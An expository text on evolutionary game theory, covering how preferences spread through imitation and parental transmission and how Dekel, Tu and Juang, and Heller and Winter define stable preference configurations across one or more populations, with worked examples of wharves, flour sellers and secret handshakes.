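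Partners learn about mutants by meeting them, so learning is slowest when mutants are rarest, unless partners warn one another. If one person in a thousand is a mutant, a partner meets one only once in a thousand encounters. Heller and Winter assume that partners can recognise the mutants as a separate group. Partners need to know how the mutants behave, but not what they believe.

Once partners have adapted, no other belief does better than the incumbents' own. A mutant who exerts effort *x* up to 0.8 gets the same effort in return and earns 0.375*x*², which reaches 0.24 at 0.8. Above 0.8, the partner's effort stops rising and the mutant's payoff falls. The weakness of matching is that if two incumbents both slipped to 0.5, each would keep matching the other, and nothing in their beliefs would bring them back to 0.8.

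### Other rules for copying

People need not choose mentors in proportion to fitness, and some plausible rules select the less fit type. Suppose cautious traders earn 1 every year, while bold traders earn 10 in four years out of ten and nothing in the others, for an average of 4. After each year, a trader looks at one randomly chosen colleague and decides whether to copy them.

An obvious rule is to copy anyone who did better. Under this rule, a cautious trader who looks at a bold one switches if the bold one had a good year, which happens with probability 0.4. A bold trader who looks at a cautious one switches after a bad year, which happens with probability 0.6. Traders therefore drift towards caution, although boldness pays four times as much on average. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, uses an example of this kind to show that the rule leads people to copy lucky payoffs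 as readily as reliable ones.

Schlag looked for rules that never lower expected payoffs in any environment, for people who remember only the latest round and see only one other person. The best of them is proportional imitation, in which a person never copies someone who did worse and copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. The rule requires known limits on payoffs, which here are 0 and 10, so a trader divides the difference by 10 to get the probability.

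Two other rules need less information. Under imitation of success, a trader looks only at the colleague's payoff and is more likely to copy the colleague if it is high. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, the lower a trader's own payoff, the more likely they are to copy a random colleague, whose payoff they ignore. *Riemannian game dynamics* (2016) credits both rules to a 1995 book by Weibull and to Björnerstedt and Weibull's *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (1996). The mentor rule most resembles imitation of success, because newcomers have no earnings of their own to compare.

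| Rule | Payoffs the copier must see | Cautious trader copies bold | Bold trader copies cautious | Net movement to bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy anyone who did better | Both | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Proportional imitation | Both | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Imitation of success | The colleague's | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Dissatisfaction | One's own | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Dissatisfied traders switch far more often than proportional imitators, but many of their switches cancel out. Proportional imitation, imitation of success and dissatisfaction all produce a net movement of 0.30, the difference in average earnings divided by 10. Let *q* be the share of bold traders, and let *f* and *g* be the average earnings of bold and cautious traders. A cautious trader looks at a bold one with frequency *q*(1 − *q*), and a bold trader looks at a cautious one equally often. The share of bold traders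 therefore grows by *q*(1 − *q*)(*f* − *g*)/10 per round, which is the replicator dynamics again.

Luck cancels out because the difference between the two switching probabilities rises linearly with the difference in payoffs. Schlag proves that every rule that never lowers expected payoffs has this property. The result also holds for two populations if people copy members of their own population and play against members of the other. Large populations then approximately follow a pair of replicator equations.

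Copying the most successful person in sight would spread the bias much faster in the flour market. Every newcomer would become biased, and the bias would pass one half in the seventh year instead of after about 250 years. But this rule also favors gamblers. Traders who earn 10 one year in twenty and nothing otherwise average 0.5, half of what a cautious trader earns, yet in a large population the year's top earners are nearly always gamblers. Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, finds that the best rule must sometimes copy the second most successful person in a sample, though it copies the most successful more often.

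Real populations probably contain people who follow different rules, and the outcome need not lie between what each rule would produce alone. In *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, Golman (2010) found games in which a mixture of copying the best and the replicator dynamics almost always reaches an equilibrium that either rule alone almost never reaches. According to *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022), if people favour strategies because they are rare or common when they copy, a strategy can survive even though another always earns more.

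The outcome also depends on whom people copy. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) discusses a result by Fernando Vega-Redondo in which imitation among identical sellers drives the price down to the cost of production. In the flour market, this would mean that each seller brings 6 units, the price is zero and no one earns anything. When two sellers face the same price, the one who brings more earns more, so a seller who copies a more successful rival ends up overproducing. The mentor rule excludes this because importers never copy millers. However, Apesteguia and colleagues show that Vega-Redondo's result fails if the sellers' fixed costs differ even slightly.

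Schlag reports an experiment by Marcin Malawski on copying between rounds of a two-population game. Over 30 percent of individuals switched to actions other than the one they had just observed, so Malawski rejected imitation as an explanation. When Malawski and Schlag informally re-examined the data, they found that differences between one's own payoff and the observed payoff influenced switching. The experiment concerns actions, which people can try for a round and then drop, rather than preferences.

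### Parents instead of mentors

Most people acquire some of their preferences before they are old enough to pick a mentor. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, model parents who judge their children's choices by their own tastes, an attitude they call imperfect empathy. Such parents want children who share their preferences, whether or not those preferences pay. A child takes on the parent's type with a probability *e*, which depends on the parent's effort, and otherwise copies a random member of the population. If type *A* has share *q*, its share grows at the rate

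q(1 − q)(e_A − e_B).

Material payoffs do not appear in this equation. The result depends on which parents try harder to pass on their type, and these are usually the minority. Without that effort, their children would probably pick up the other type from a stranger, whereas parents in the majority can rely largely on society to pass on theirs.

In the simplest case, effort *e* costs a parent *e*²/2, and the parent gains *v* from having a like-minded child. The parent's best effort is then *v* times the share of people who are not of the parent's type. Suppose *v* is 0.6 for altruists and 0.3 for materialists. Both types make an effort of 0.2 when two thirds of the population are altruists, and the population moves to that mix from any starting point that includes both types. Under the mentor rule, a type that always earned more would take over the whole population.

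Bisin and Verdier show that a mix can also persist when the types have different numbers of children, although the more fertile type then has a larger share. But the mix depends on family and society being substitutes. If parents succeed only when a role model from outside the family shares their type, the majority's efforts can be more effective, and one type takes over.

Parents who ignore which trait is fittest can survive natural selection. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *Agents with imperfect empathy may survive natural selection*, compare them with parents who always give their children the currently fittest trait, which lowers fitness somewhat if that trait differs from the parents' own. Suppose a child whose trait suits the surroundings has a fitness of 10, an unsuited child has 8, and changing the trait subtracts 1.5. If the surroundings change every generation, families that always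 adapt get 8.5 each time. Families that never adapt alternate between 10 and 8, so they grow by a factor of √80, or about 8.94, per generation on average.

With these numbers, the families that never adapt win if the surroundings change in more than about 69 percent of generations. That threshold is at least one half whatever numbers we choose, so the argument applies only to traits whose usefulness reverses in more than half of generations.

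### What a newcomer has to see

Someone who copies an action needs to see what another person did and how it turned out. A preference is harder to copy, because it also determines what its owner would do against opponents who rarely or never appear.

In the input game, a newcomer to population 2 repeatedly sees a mentor exert 0.8. The newcomer might learn to exert 0.8 but not to match a partner who exerts less. This newcomer earns 0.24 like everyone else, so selection does not correct the mistake. But people who always exert 0.8 never punish an unbiased mutant in population 1, who keeps earning 0.256 from them. If these people make up more than fifteen sixteenths of population 2, unbiased mutants earn more than the incumbents of population 1 and spread. Cooperation therefore depends on newcomers learning to match lower effort, which their mentors almost never have occasion to do.

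A newcomer may be able to acquire a mentor's type indirectly if it comes with something easier to copy. Heller and Winter note that a person's beliefs can stay biased because they read a partisan newspaper, consult biased experts, passionately follow a religion or ideology, or have a trait such as narcissism or naivety. A newcomer can subscribe to a mentor's newspaper or join the same church, but narcissism is probably harder to copy.

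The newcomer also has to recognise success and measure it in material terms. Someone who has spent a fortune to ruin a rival may be delighted. If newcomers chose the most contented mentors, selection would favour people who are easy to please. The same problem arises if people imitate others when they are dissatisfied, since an importer who loves selling may be content with a poor profit.

Masuda (2013), in *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals*, argues that subjective payoffs are comparable only between people who value outcomes the same way. In Masuda's model, people therefore copy only those who share their preferences. Actions spread within each group, but the groups' sizes never change, so imitation does not select among preferences.

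The mentor rule avoids this only if newcomers judge everyone by a common standard, such as wealth. They must care enough about wealth to choose a mentor by it, and then adopt that mentor's preferences, which may give wealth little weight.

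## When does a set of preferences count as stable?

When newcomers copy people who earn more, the mix of types in a population stops changing once every type in it earns the same. The mix may still change later if someone with a new preference arrives and earns more than everyone else.

Dekel and colleagues turned this idea into a general definition of stability for a single population, and Tu and Juang extended it to several. In both papers, mutants can have any preference. This avoids the difficulty in the flour market, where the stable outcome depended on whether sellers could differ in their taste for selling or in their spite. Widekind (2008), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, had already given a similar definition for two populations, though Tu and Juang point out that the book gives illustrative examples rather than a general study.

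### A town with two wharves

Carters and boatmen are paired at random to transfer cargo, and each goes to either the upper or the lower wharf. If they go to different wharves, neither earns anything. At the upper wharf, each earns 3. At the lower wharf, the carter earns 2 and the boatman 6, because the carter has a longer journey and the boatman avoids a long row upstream. Each knows the other's type before setting out. The table lists the carter's payoff first.

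| | Boatman at upper wharf | Boatman at lower wharf |
|---|---|---|
| **Carter at upper wharf** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Carter at lower wharf** | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Meeting at the upper wharf and meeting at the lower wharf are both strict Nash equilibria. Both are Pareto efficient, because moving the meeting from the upper wharf to the lower reduces the carter's payoff by 1, and moving it back reduces the boatman's by 3.

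Suppose the town uses the upper wharf and all its carters and boatmen are loyalists, who like the upper wharf so much that they would go there whatever the other person did. To tell whether this arrangement is stable, we need to specify what it consists of, who might disturb it, and what counts as a disturbance.

### From a configuration to an invasion barrier

A configuration consists of the types present in each population, their shares, and the equilibrium they play. It includes the equilibrium because types alone do not determine what people do. For example, a town of materialists could use either wharf, and boatmen would earn twice as much at one as at the other.

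Within each population, all incumbents must earn the same, or their shares would already be changing. Tu and Juang do not have to impose this condition separately, because the rest of their definition implies it. If some carters earned more than others, a mutant carter could behave exactly like the best-paid carters and get the same treatment from boatmen. This mutant would earn more than the worst-paid carters, so the configuration would not be stable.

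Tu and Juang then let mutants enter, with at most one new type in each population at a time. Let *ε* be the mutants' share of the carters and *δ* their share of the boatmen. The shares of the incumbent types shrink in proportion. People can tell a mutant from an incumbent even if the two have the same preferences.

After mutants enter, people settle into a focal equilibrium, in which incumbents treat each other as before. Tu and Juang justify this by arguing that people keep to their habits in familiar surroundings. An encounter with a mutant is unfamiliar, so Tu and Juang allow any equilibrium between the incumbent and the mutant. If mutants make up 1 percent of each population, about 98 percent of encounters are still between incumbents, and behaviour in the town hardly changes. This definition requires types to be visible. When types are hidden, incumbents cannot treat mutants differently,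 so the definition has to allow for small changes in how they treat everyone.

A configuration is stable if there is an invasion barrier, a share greater than zero, with the following property. Whenever the mutants' share of each population is below the barrier, every focal equilibrium has one of two results:

- in at least one of the populations that mutants entered, the mutants earn less than every incumbent type; or
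- in each population, all types earn the same, mutants included.

The word "every" makes this a demanding definition. Suppose the carters were not loyalists but were indifferent between the wharves and habitually used the upper one. A mutant boatman who insisted on the lower wharf would earn 6 if the carters went along and nothing if they kept to their habit. Either response is an equilibrium because the carters are indifferent. By Tu and Juang's definition the configuration is unstable, since the mutant succeeds in one of the two equilibria. Heller and Winter also define a weaker kind of stability, which requires only that mutants do no better than incumbents in at least one focal equilibrium, and the configuration meets that requirement.

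The loyalists pass the demanding one, but only against mutants who are rare enough. The most dangerous mutants are people who are indifferent among all outcomes, since any action at all is a best reply for them. Suppose that indifferent mutants enter both populations and behave as follows:

- Indifferent carters and indifferent boatmen meet each other at the lower wharf.
- Indifferent carters meet loyal boatmen at the upper wharf.
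- Indifferent boatmen who are due to meet a loyal carter turn up at the upper wharf only two times in three.

A loyal carter then earns 2 on average from an indifferent boatman, because a third of the meetings fail. An indifferent carter also earns 2 from an indifferent boatman, at the lower wharf. Both kinds of carter earn 3 from loyal boatmen, so they tie. The loyal boatmen earn 3 from everyone. The indifferent boatmen earn 2 from loyal carters and 6 from indifferent ones, which comes to

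2(1 − ε) + 6ε = 2 + 4ε.

This exceeds 3 if more than a quarter of the carters are mutants. The mutant boatmen then earn more than the loyal ones, and the mutant carters earn no less than the loyal ones, so the loyalists have failed to keep the mutants out. Below a quarter, the mutant boatmen earn less than the loyal ones. No other preferences or behaviour would let mutants succeed at a lower share, so the invasion barrier in this town is one quarter.

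Tu and Juang show that the barriers against different kinds of mutant cannot shrink towards zero, even though there are infinitely many possible preferences. Whatever another mutant would do in equilibrium, an indifferent mutant could also do, and the incumbents could respond in the same way. A barrier that holds against indifferent mutants in every focal equilibrium therefore holds against all mutants.

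### Why mutants who fit in can stay

A materialist boatman who enters the loyalists' town goes to the upper wharf, because the carters are always there, and earns 3 like everyone else. Selection neither removes this mutant nor helps it spread. The definition must allow this because every preference has countless others that lead to the same choices, such as a love of the upper wharf that is twice as strong. If stability required every mutant to earn less than the incumbents, no configuration would be stable.

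Maynard Smith made a similar allowance for inherited strategies in 1982, when he called a strategy neutrally stable if mutants could do as well as it but no better. Because new preference types can enter a stable configuration without changing behaviour, Tu and Juang focus on which outcomes last rather than which preferences emerge. They call a pair of strategies stable if at least one stable configuration produces it.

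An outcome can be stable even if some sets of preferences that lead to it are not. Materialists on both sides could also use the upper wharf, but a boatman who visibly insisted on the lower one would draw a materialist carter there, because the carter would rather earn 2 than nothing. The boatman would then earn 6 instead of 3. Loyal carters prevent this by staying at the upper wharf. They make its use a stable outcome, although an observer who watched the town in normal times could not distinguish them from materialists.

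An outcome that meets Tu and Juang's definition is protected against a small group of mutants, but a slow build-up of mutants who at first do no harm can still upset it. Materialist carters who enter the loyalists' town also earn 3, so nothing stops their share from rising by chance. Once they made up more than half of the carters, a boatman who insisted on the lower wharf would earn more than 3 on average, even though every meeting with a loyal carter would fail. Such boatmen would spread, and the town would move to the lower wharf. Tu and Juang acknowledge that occasional mutations can make populations drift between types.

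### Mutants in one population or in both

Heller and Winter adapt the definition of Dekel and colleagues to two populations differently, by letting mutants enter only one population at a time. This is much simpler because the mutants meet only incumbents, so their earnings do not depend on how many of them there are, and the barrier has no real effect. The configuration is stable if no mutant can earn more against the other population's incumbents than the incumbents of its own population do. This condition is the same if several kinds of mutant enter the same population together, because they never meet each other.

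In the stag hunt, the two versions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that all beaters and archers love hunting hare so much that they hunt nothing else, and each earns 1. A mutant beater who insists on stag earns nothing, and a materialist mutant hunts hare like everyone else and earns 1. The same holds for mutant archers. No mutant earns more than 1, so hunting hare is stable if mutants can enter only one population.

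Suppose materialists now enter both populations. They hunt hare with the incumbents as before, but a materialist beater and a materialist archer can hunt stag together and earn 2 each. If materialists make up a share *ε* of the beaters and *δ* of the archers, materialist beaters earn 1 + *δ* on average and materialist archers 1 + *ε*, while incumbents earn 1. Both groups of mutants therefore spread, however few they are at first. Game theorists call this a secret handshake because the mutants act like incumbents towards incumbents but reach a better outcome with each other.

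Such a handshake requires suitable mutants among both the beaters and the archers, but they need not appear at the same moment. A materialist beater who arrives alone does as well as the other beaters, so selection does not remove this type, and some may still be present when the first materialist archer appears. If an analysis introduces mutants into one population at a time and lets those who do as well as the incumbents remain, it also needs to cover what happens when such mutants from the two populations meet. Tu and Juang do this by letting mutants enter both populations at once.

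Mutants from different populations can succeed together without any agreement. Tu and Juang stress that their model has no mechanism for forming coalitions. Each mutant plays an equilibrium with whichever opponent it meets, although the result can look like a conspiracy.

### Judging each population separately or adding up

When mutants enter both populations, one group of mutants may gain while the other loses. Suppose materialists enter the loyalists' town as both carters and boatmen. They meet loyalists at the upper wharf but each other at the lower one, which is also an equilibrium between materialists. Materialist carters then earn 3 − *δ*, less than the loyal carters' 3, and materialist boatmen earn 3 + 3*ε*, more than the loyal boatmen's 3.

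Tu and Juang follow Cressman and judge each population separately, so the materialist carters' loss is enough to make the entry fail. They reason that the winning mutants depend on the losing ones. As materialist carters die out, materialist boatmen have fewer people to meet at the lower wharf and lose their advantage.

This holds under the mentor rule. If materialists start as 1 percent of each population and newcomers choose mentors in proportion to earnings, the materialist boatmen increase only to about 4 percent by the time the materialist carters have disappeared. From then on, the materialist boatmen earn 3 like other boatmen, and everyone uses the upper wharf. But the process is extremely slow, because a materialist carter loses only 1, and only in the rare meetings with materialist boatmen. If a tenth of each population leaves every year, the materialist carters take about 2,700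 years to fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. In a town of ordinary size, chance would probably determine their survival long before selection did.

By Taylor's criterion, the incumbents withstand the mutants if

f₁(incumbents) + f₂(incumbents) > f₁(mutants) + f₂(mutants),

where *f₁* and *f₂* are average material payoffs in the two populations. Selten's device of assigning roles at random leads to almost the same condition, since a person's average payoff is then half the sum of what they earn in the two roles. The mutants' share is necessarily the same in both roles, because the same people fill them, and with equal shares Selten's condition and Taylor's coincide.

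The materialists who meet at the lower wharf pass this test. A carter and a boatman together earn 6 at the upper wharf and 8 at the lower one, so with a mutant share of *ε* on each side, the mutants' payoffs sum to 6 + 2*ε* and the incumbents' to 6. The upper wharf is therefore not stable by Taylor's criterion. Tu and Juang give the general argument, which applies to any Pareto efficient strict equilibrium whose total payoff is not the highest available. Mutants can behave like incumbents when they meet incumbents, and choose the outcome with the highest total when they meet each other.

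Adding earnings across the two populations gives the stricter test. If the incumbents earn more in total than the mutants, they must earn more in at least one population, so they also pass when each population is judged separately. The reverse does not hold, as the loyalists show. When each population is judged separately, both wharves can be stable, and the definition does not determine which one the town will use.

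Heller and Winter remark that simultaneous entry would call for a stricter condition than their own, and the one they sketch is stricter still. If mutants do as well as incumbents against the other population's incumbents, then the incumbents of both populations would have to do better than the mutants against the other population's mutants. The loyal carters meet this condition, since they earn 3 against a materialist boatman, while a materialist carter earns 2. The loyal boatmen do not, since they earn 3 against a materialist carter, while a materialist boatman earns 6. The lower wharf would also fail, because mutants who met at the upper one would raise the carter's payoff from 2 to 3. Neither wharf would therefore be stable under this condition, even though every move between them makes someone worse off.

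### Why the tests agree for inherited strategies

Cressman's and Taylor's criteria agree for inherited strategies because a player with an inherited strategy acts the same way against everyone. For example, a mutant carter born to use the lower wharf goes there even when matched with an incumbent, who is waiting at the upper one. The table compares such mutants with the materialists, with mutants making up a share *ε* of both populations in each case.

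| | Carters | Boatmen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inherited strategies: incumbents** | 3 − 3ε | 3 − 3ε | 6 − 6ε |
| **Inherited strategies: mutants** | 2ε | 6ε | 8ε |
| **Visible preferences: incumbents** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Visible preferences: mutants** | 3 − ε | 3 + 3ε | 6 + 2ε |

With *ε* at 1 percent, the mutants with inherited strategies earn 0.02 and 0.06 while the incumbents earn 2.97. The mutants do worse in both populations, so they also do worse in total. The same happens at any strict Nash equilibrium. Deviating lowers a mutant's payoff in nearly every encounter, and if mutants are rare enough, their gains from meeting each other cannot make up for the loss. An equilibrium that is not strict, like the one in the game of chicken, fails by either criterion. Tu and Juang add that the criteria also agree in their weaker forms, which allow ties.

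People who see each other's types can adjust their behavior to each opponent. The materialists lose nothing when they meet loyalists, so the comparison depends entirely on what happens when mutants meet each other. In those meetings, one side's loss can be smaller than the other's gain, so whether the preferences count as stable can depend on whether we add the two together.

### Which test fits copying

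New carters copy only carters, so the gains of materialist boatmen cannot keep materialist carters from dying out. It therefore makes sense to judge each population separately when preferences spread by copying.

The sum also depends on how we measure payoffs in the two populations. Suppose we measure carters' payoffs in a smaller currency, so that each number is four times as large. The upper wharf then pays the carter 12 and the boatman 3, while the lower wharf pays them 8 and 6, so the upper wharf now has the higher total instead of the lower. This doesn't affect copying among carters, because the mentor rule depends only on the ratio of one carter's earnings to another's. Taylor's criterion makes sense only if a unit gained by a boatman can offset a unit lost by a carter in the process that spreads the types.

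That can happen when the two roles share a line of inheritance. A gene that affects behaviour in both sons and daughters can spread if it helps daughters more than it harms sons. Likewise, if everyone in the town worked half the year as a carter and half as a boatman, materialists would earn more over the year than loyalists, and the upper wharf would eventually fall out of use.

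## Which outcomes survive when preferences are visible?

If people can see each other's preferences and mutants may have any preference, only Pareto efficient outcomes can be stable. Tu and Juang prove this for any number of populations, provided mutants can enter all of them at once. Their proof generalises the secret handshake, which let materialist beaters and archers hunt stag together when everyone else hunted hare.

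### The secret handshake

Arthur Robson introduced the secret handshake in 1990, for inherited strategies. *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) describes Robson's mutants as carrying a signal that incumbents don't notice. When two mutants meet, they recognize each other by the signal and reach a better outcome than usual. A mutant who gets no signal back acts like an incumbent. The mutants never do worse than incumbents and sometimes do better, so they can invade any population that plays inefficiently.

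Visible preferences can replace the signal in a secret handshake. Herold and Kuzmics point out that the handshake is then no longer secret, because incumbents can see who is a mutant. But an incumbent who cares only about the two players' actions has no reason to treat a mutant differently, as long as the mutant acts like an incumbent.

Suppose that incumbents of type *s* in population 1 and type *t* in population 2 earn *v₁* and *v₂* when they meet, and that another outcome would give them *w₁* and *w₂*, with neither payoff lower and at least one higher. Mutants who are indifferent among all outcomes then enter population 1 with share *ε* and population 2 with share *δ*. Against incumbents, mutants in population 1 act like *s* and mutants in population 2 act like *t*, and the incumbents respond as they would to those types. When two mutants meet, they choose the outcome that gives *w₁* and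 *w₂*. This behaviour is an equilibrium because every action is optimal for an indifferent mutant.

The mutants' payoffs differ from those of the types they copy only when they meet other mutants:

F₁(mutant) − F₁(s) = δ·(w₁ − v₁),

F₂(mutant) − F₂(t) = ε·(w₂ − v₂).

Neither difference is negative and at least one is positive, however small *ε* and *δ* are. So there is no invasion barrier, and the original configuration is unstable.

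### A cartel of flour sellers

Indifferent mutants make the proof short, but mutants with more definite preferences can often invade too. In the flour market, selection on a taste for selling led importers and millers to bring 4.8 units each and earn 11.52. Matchers are mutants who want only to bring exactly as much as the other seller. A biased seller's best reply to 4.8 is 4.8, so a matcher who meets one also brings 4.8 and earns 11.52. Two matchers are content with any equal amounts, so they can settle on 3 units each. The price is then 6, and each earns 18.

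If matchers make up 1 percent of each population, they earn 11.58 on average while the biased sellers still earn 11.52. This small lead makes the old outcome unstable, although it would take a long time to have much effect.

The argument fails if mutants can enter only one population. Suppose that all millers have the bias of 2.4 and a mutant importer brings *x*. The miller replies with (14.4 − *x*)/2, so the importer earns *x*(4.8 − *x*/2). The maximum is 11.52, at *x* = 4.8, which is what incumbent importers earn, so no preference would earn a mutant importer more. The same is true of a mutant miller. The inefficient outcome is therefore stable by Heller and Winter's definition, which lets mutants enter one population at a time, but unstable by Tu and Juang's.

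Once matchers have taken over both populations, 3 units each is a stable outcome. If an importer brings *x* units to a market, a matching miller also brings *x*, so the importer earns *x*(12 − 2*x*), which is highest at *x* = 3. Rare mutants in both populations cannot gain together either, because two matchers already earn 36 between them, the most that any two sellers can earn.

This outcome is efficient only for the sellers. Their customers, who are not players in the game, pay 6 instead of 2.40.

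Efficiency also doesn't determine how the sellers divide their gains. They must bring 6 units in total, but any split is efficient. If importers insisted on bringing half as much as the miller, and millers on bringing twice as much as the importer, the importer could settle on 2 units and the miller on 4, earning 12 and 24. Rare mutants could not destabilize this outcome either.

### Why every match must pay the same

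Tu and Juang show that when preferences are visible, the incumbents of a population must earn the same payoff in every match with an incumbent of the other population, not just on average.

The town with two wharves shows why. A meeting at the upper wharf pays the carter and the boatman 3 each, and a meeting at the lower wharf pays the carter 2 and the boatman 6. Suppose there are two types of carter, A and B, and two types of boatman, X and Y, all equally common. A meets X at the upper wharf and Y at the lower, while B does the reverse. Every carter then averages 2.5 and every boatman 4.5, and every meeting is efficient.

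A mutant carter who insists on the upper wharf can upset this arrangement. X already goes there to meet A, and Y already goes there to meet B, so both can go there to meet the mutant, who earns 3 every time. More generally, if one incumbent earns more than another against some type of opponent, a mutant can copy the first incumbent against that type and the second against everyone else, and so earn more than the second.

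Two types of carter might also earn the same while one of them leaves boatmen better off. Then a mutant carter can act like the less generous type towards incumbents and like the more generous type towards mutant boatmen. The mutant carter earns as much as incumbent carters, and the mutant boatmen earn more than the incumbents they copy. A stable configuration therefore has a single pair of payoffs, one for each population, even if its members' preferences vary.

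### Which efficient outcomes are stable?

Tu and Juang prove that in two-player games with finitely many actions, every Pareto efficient outcome that is also a strict Nash equilibrium in material payoffs is stable. Both wharves satisfy this condition. Efficient outcomes that don't satisfy it may be unstable.

The proof supports such an outcome by assuming that everyone in each population prefers to play their part in it whatever the other person does, like the carters and boatmen loyal to the upper wharf. Mutants who act differently towards these incumbents lose, because the equilibrium is strict. Mutants who act differently only towards each other cannot both gain, because the outcome is efficient.

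The difficulty is with mutants who deviate towards incumbents only occasionally, like the mutant boatmen who missed some of their meetings with loyal carters. The invasion barrier against those boatmen was one quarter because, when two mutants met at the lower wharf, the carter lost 1 and the boatman gained 3. With a loss of *l* and a gain of *g*, the barrier would be *l*/(*l* + *g*). Now suppose that mutants could choose among many possible trades, in which the carter's loss became smaller and smaller relative to the boatman's gain. The barriers for these trades would shrink towards zero, so no single barrier would work against all of them.

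Tu and Juang rule this out by looking at the pairs of payoffs that two players can reach by choosing their strategies independently. The trades would require the graph of these pairs to have a frontier that curves smoothly outward and becomes flat at the equilibrium, which never happens in a finite two-player game.

### A stable outcome that is not an equilibrium

An efficient outcome can also be stable without being a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Tu and Juang's example is the Battle of the Sexes, which Richard Dawkins described in 1976. A surviving child adds 15 to each parent's payoff, and raising it subtracts 20 in total. A faithful male takes half of that loss, while a philanderer leaves the female with all of it. A coy female insists on a long courtship, which subtracts 3 from each partner's payoff and drives philanderers away, while a fast female skips the courtship. The table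 lists the male's payoff first.

| | Coy | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| **Philandering** | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

Materialists cannot settle on any one of these four outcomes. If females are fast, males do better by philandering. Females then do better by being coy. Once females are coy, males do better by being faithful, and females then do better by being fast. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed, with males faithful five times in eight and females coy five times in six. Males then earn 2.5 on average and females 1.25. This equilibrium is not strict, so there is no evolutionarily stable strategy if individuals inherit strategies.

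With visible preferences, however, faithful males and fast females can be a stable outcome, in which everyone earns 5. The following preferences support it:

- Males prefer to be faithful to a coy female, and are indifferent between being faithful and philandering with a fast one.
- Females prefer to be coy with a philanderer, and are indifferent between being coy and fast with a faithful male.

A male with these preferences is faithful if there is any chance that the female will be coy, and a female is fast only if the male is certain to be faithful. Incumbent females are therefore coy with a mutant male who philanders even occasionally, and he earns at most 2 from them. Tu and Juang calculate that he earns less than incumbent males as long as mutants make up less than three sixteenths of females, even if he earns 15 from every mutant female. Males are still faithful to a mutant female who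 is sometimes coy, but she loses 3 whenever she insists on a courtship.

Mutants of both sexes might treat incumbents as other incumbents do, and philander only with each other. The mutant males would then earn 15 from each encounter with a mutant female, but the mutant females would lose 5 each time and die out, which would end the males' advantage.

A visibly materialist male does badly here too. He would philander if he expected the female to be fast, so in equilibrium incumbent females are coy with him at least five times in six. He earns at most 2.5 from them, half of what an incumbent male earns.

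The weakness of this example is that incumbent males don't care whether they are faithful to a fast female and only happen to be faithful. If they even slightly preferred philandering, the outcome would not survive. Tu and Juang's definition protects it by assuming that incumbents keep behaving the same way with each other. The outcome does have some independent support from a 2009 model by John McNamara and colleagues, which Tu and Juang cite. In that model, which describes mating in more detail, all males help and all females are fast if broods rarely survive without male help or if males are numerous enough.

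### One population or two

The same game can have different stable outcomes depending on whether its players come from one population or two. Suppose two carts meet at a narrow bridge, and each driver either gives way or goes first. If one gives way and the other goes first, each earns 12. If both give way, they waste some time and earn 10 each. If both go first, they crash and earn nothing.

| | Give way | Go first |
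|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 10, 10 | 12, 12 |
| **Go first** | 12, 12 | 0, 0 |

If the drivers come from one population and have the same type, nothing determines which of them should go first, so both must give way with the same probability *p*. Each then earns 10*p*² + 24*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which reaches its maximum of about 10.29 at *p* = 6/7. This outcome is stable by Dekel and colleagues' definition for a single population. Mutants of a new type face the same problem when they meet each other, so they cannot do better.

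Now suppose one population drives uphill and the other downhill. If mutants enter both populations, a downhill mutant can go first whenever it meets an uphill mutant, which gives way. Both earn 12, so the outcome worth 10.29 is no longer stable. The rule that downhill carts go first is stable because it is an efficient strict equilibrium. The opposite rule is stable for the same reason.

### Several kinds of mutant at once

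So far, at most one new type has entered each population at a time. If two new types entered the single population of drivers together, they could also earn 12 from each other, because they could use their types to decide who goes first. Allowing several new types at once makes stability harder to achieve in two populations as well.

Suppose the town builds a third wharf, on an island, where the carter earns 6 and the boatman 2. As before, they earn nothing if they go to different wharves. Meeting at the upper wharf, which pays 3 each, is still a strict equilibrium. It is still efficient, because every other wharf pays one of them less than 3, and if they choose wharves by separate coin tosses, they miss each other too often to improve on 3 each. By Tu and Juang's theorem, this outcome is stable against one new type in each population.

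Two new types in each population, red and blue, can upset it. These mutants all use the upper wharf with incumbents. When a mutant carter meets a mutant boatman, they use the lower wharf if their colours match and the island if they differ. If the colours are equally common, each mutant earns (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average from other mutants. With mutants making up a share *ε* of each population, they earn 3 + *ε* on average, while incumbents earn 3.

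Mutants can use the colours to alternate between the two wharves without missing each other. An outcome of a two-player game can therefore withstand any number of new types only if it is efficient even when compared with averages of other outcomes. Any strict equilibrium that meets this condition does withstand them. In the original town, without the island, the upper wharf meets it because it gives the carter the highest possible payoff. An outcome that maximizes the players' total payoff always meets it, since no average can have a higher total.

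### What changes with three populations

With three populations, an efficient strict equilibrium may be unstable even against one new type in each population. Suppose that a carter, a boatman and a porter work together and normally earn 10 each. The boatman can also do a favour for the carter, the carter for the porter, and the porter for the boatman. Each favour costs the giver 1, earns the receiver 2 and costs the third person 3.

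Doing no favours is a strict equilibrium, because a favour always lowers its giver's earnings. It is also efficient, because each favour lowers the three people's total earnings by 2. Suppose the incumbents never do favours, whatever anyone else does.

Now a mutant type enters each population. The mutants do a favour only when exactly two of them are working with an incumbent, who then bears the cost of 3. A mutant carter gains 2 when working with a mutant boatman and an incumbent porter, and loses 1 when working with a mutant porter and an incumbent boatman. If mutants make up a share *ε* of each population, the average earnings are

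mutant carter: 10 + ε(1 − ε),

incumbent carter: 10 − 3ε².

The figures are the same for boatmen and porters, so the mutants spread in all three populations. They lose in some matches but gain more in others by exploiting an incumbent. When three mutants meet, they have no incumbent to exploit and do no favours. Mutants cannot spread this way in a two-player game, because two mutants who meet have no third player to exploit. Tu and Juang construct three-player games in which mutants succeed in a similar way no matter how the incumbents respond.

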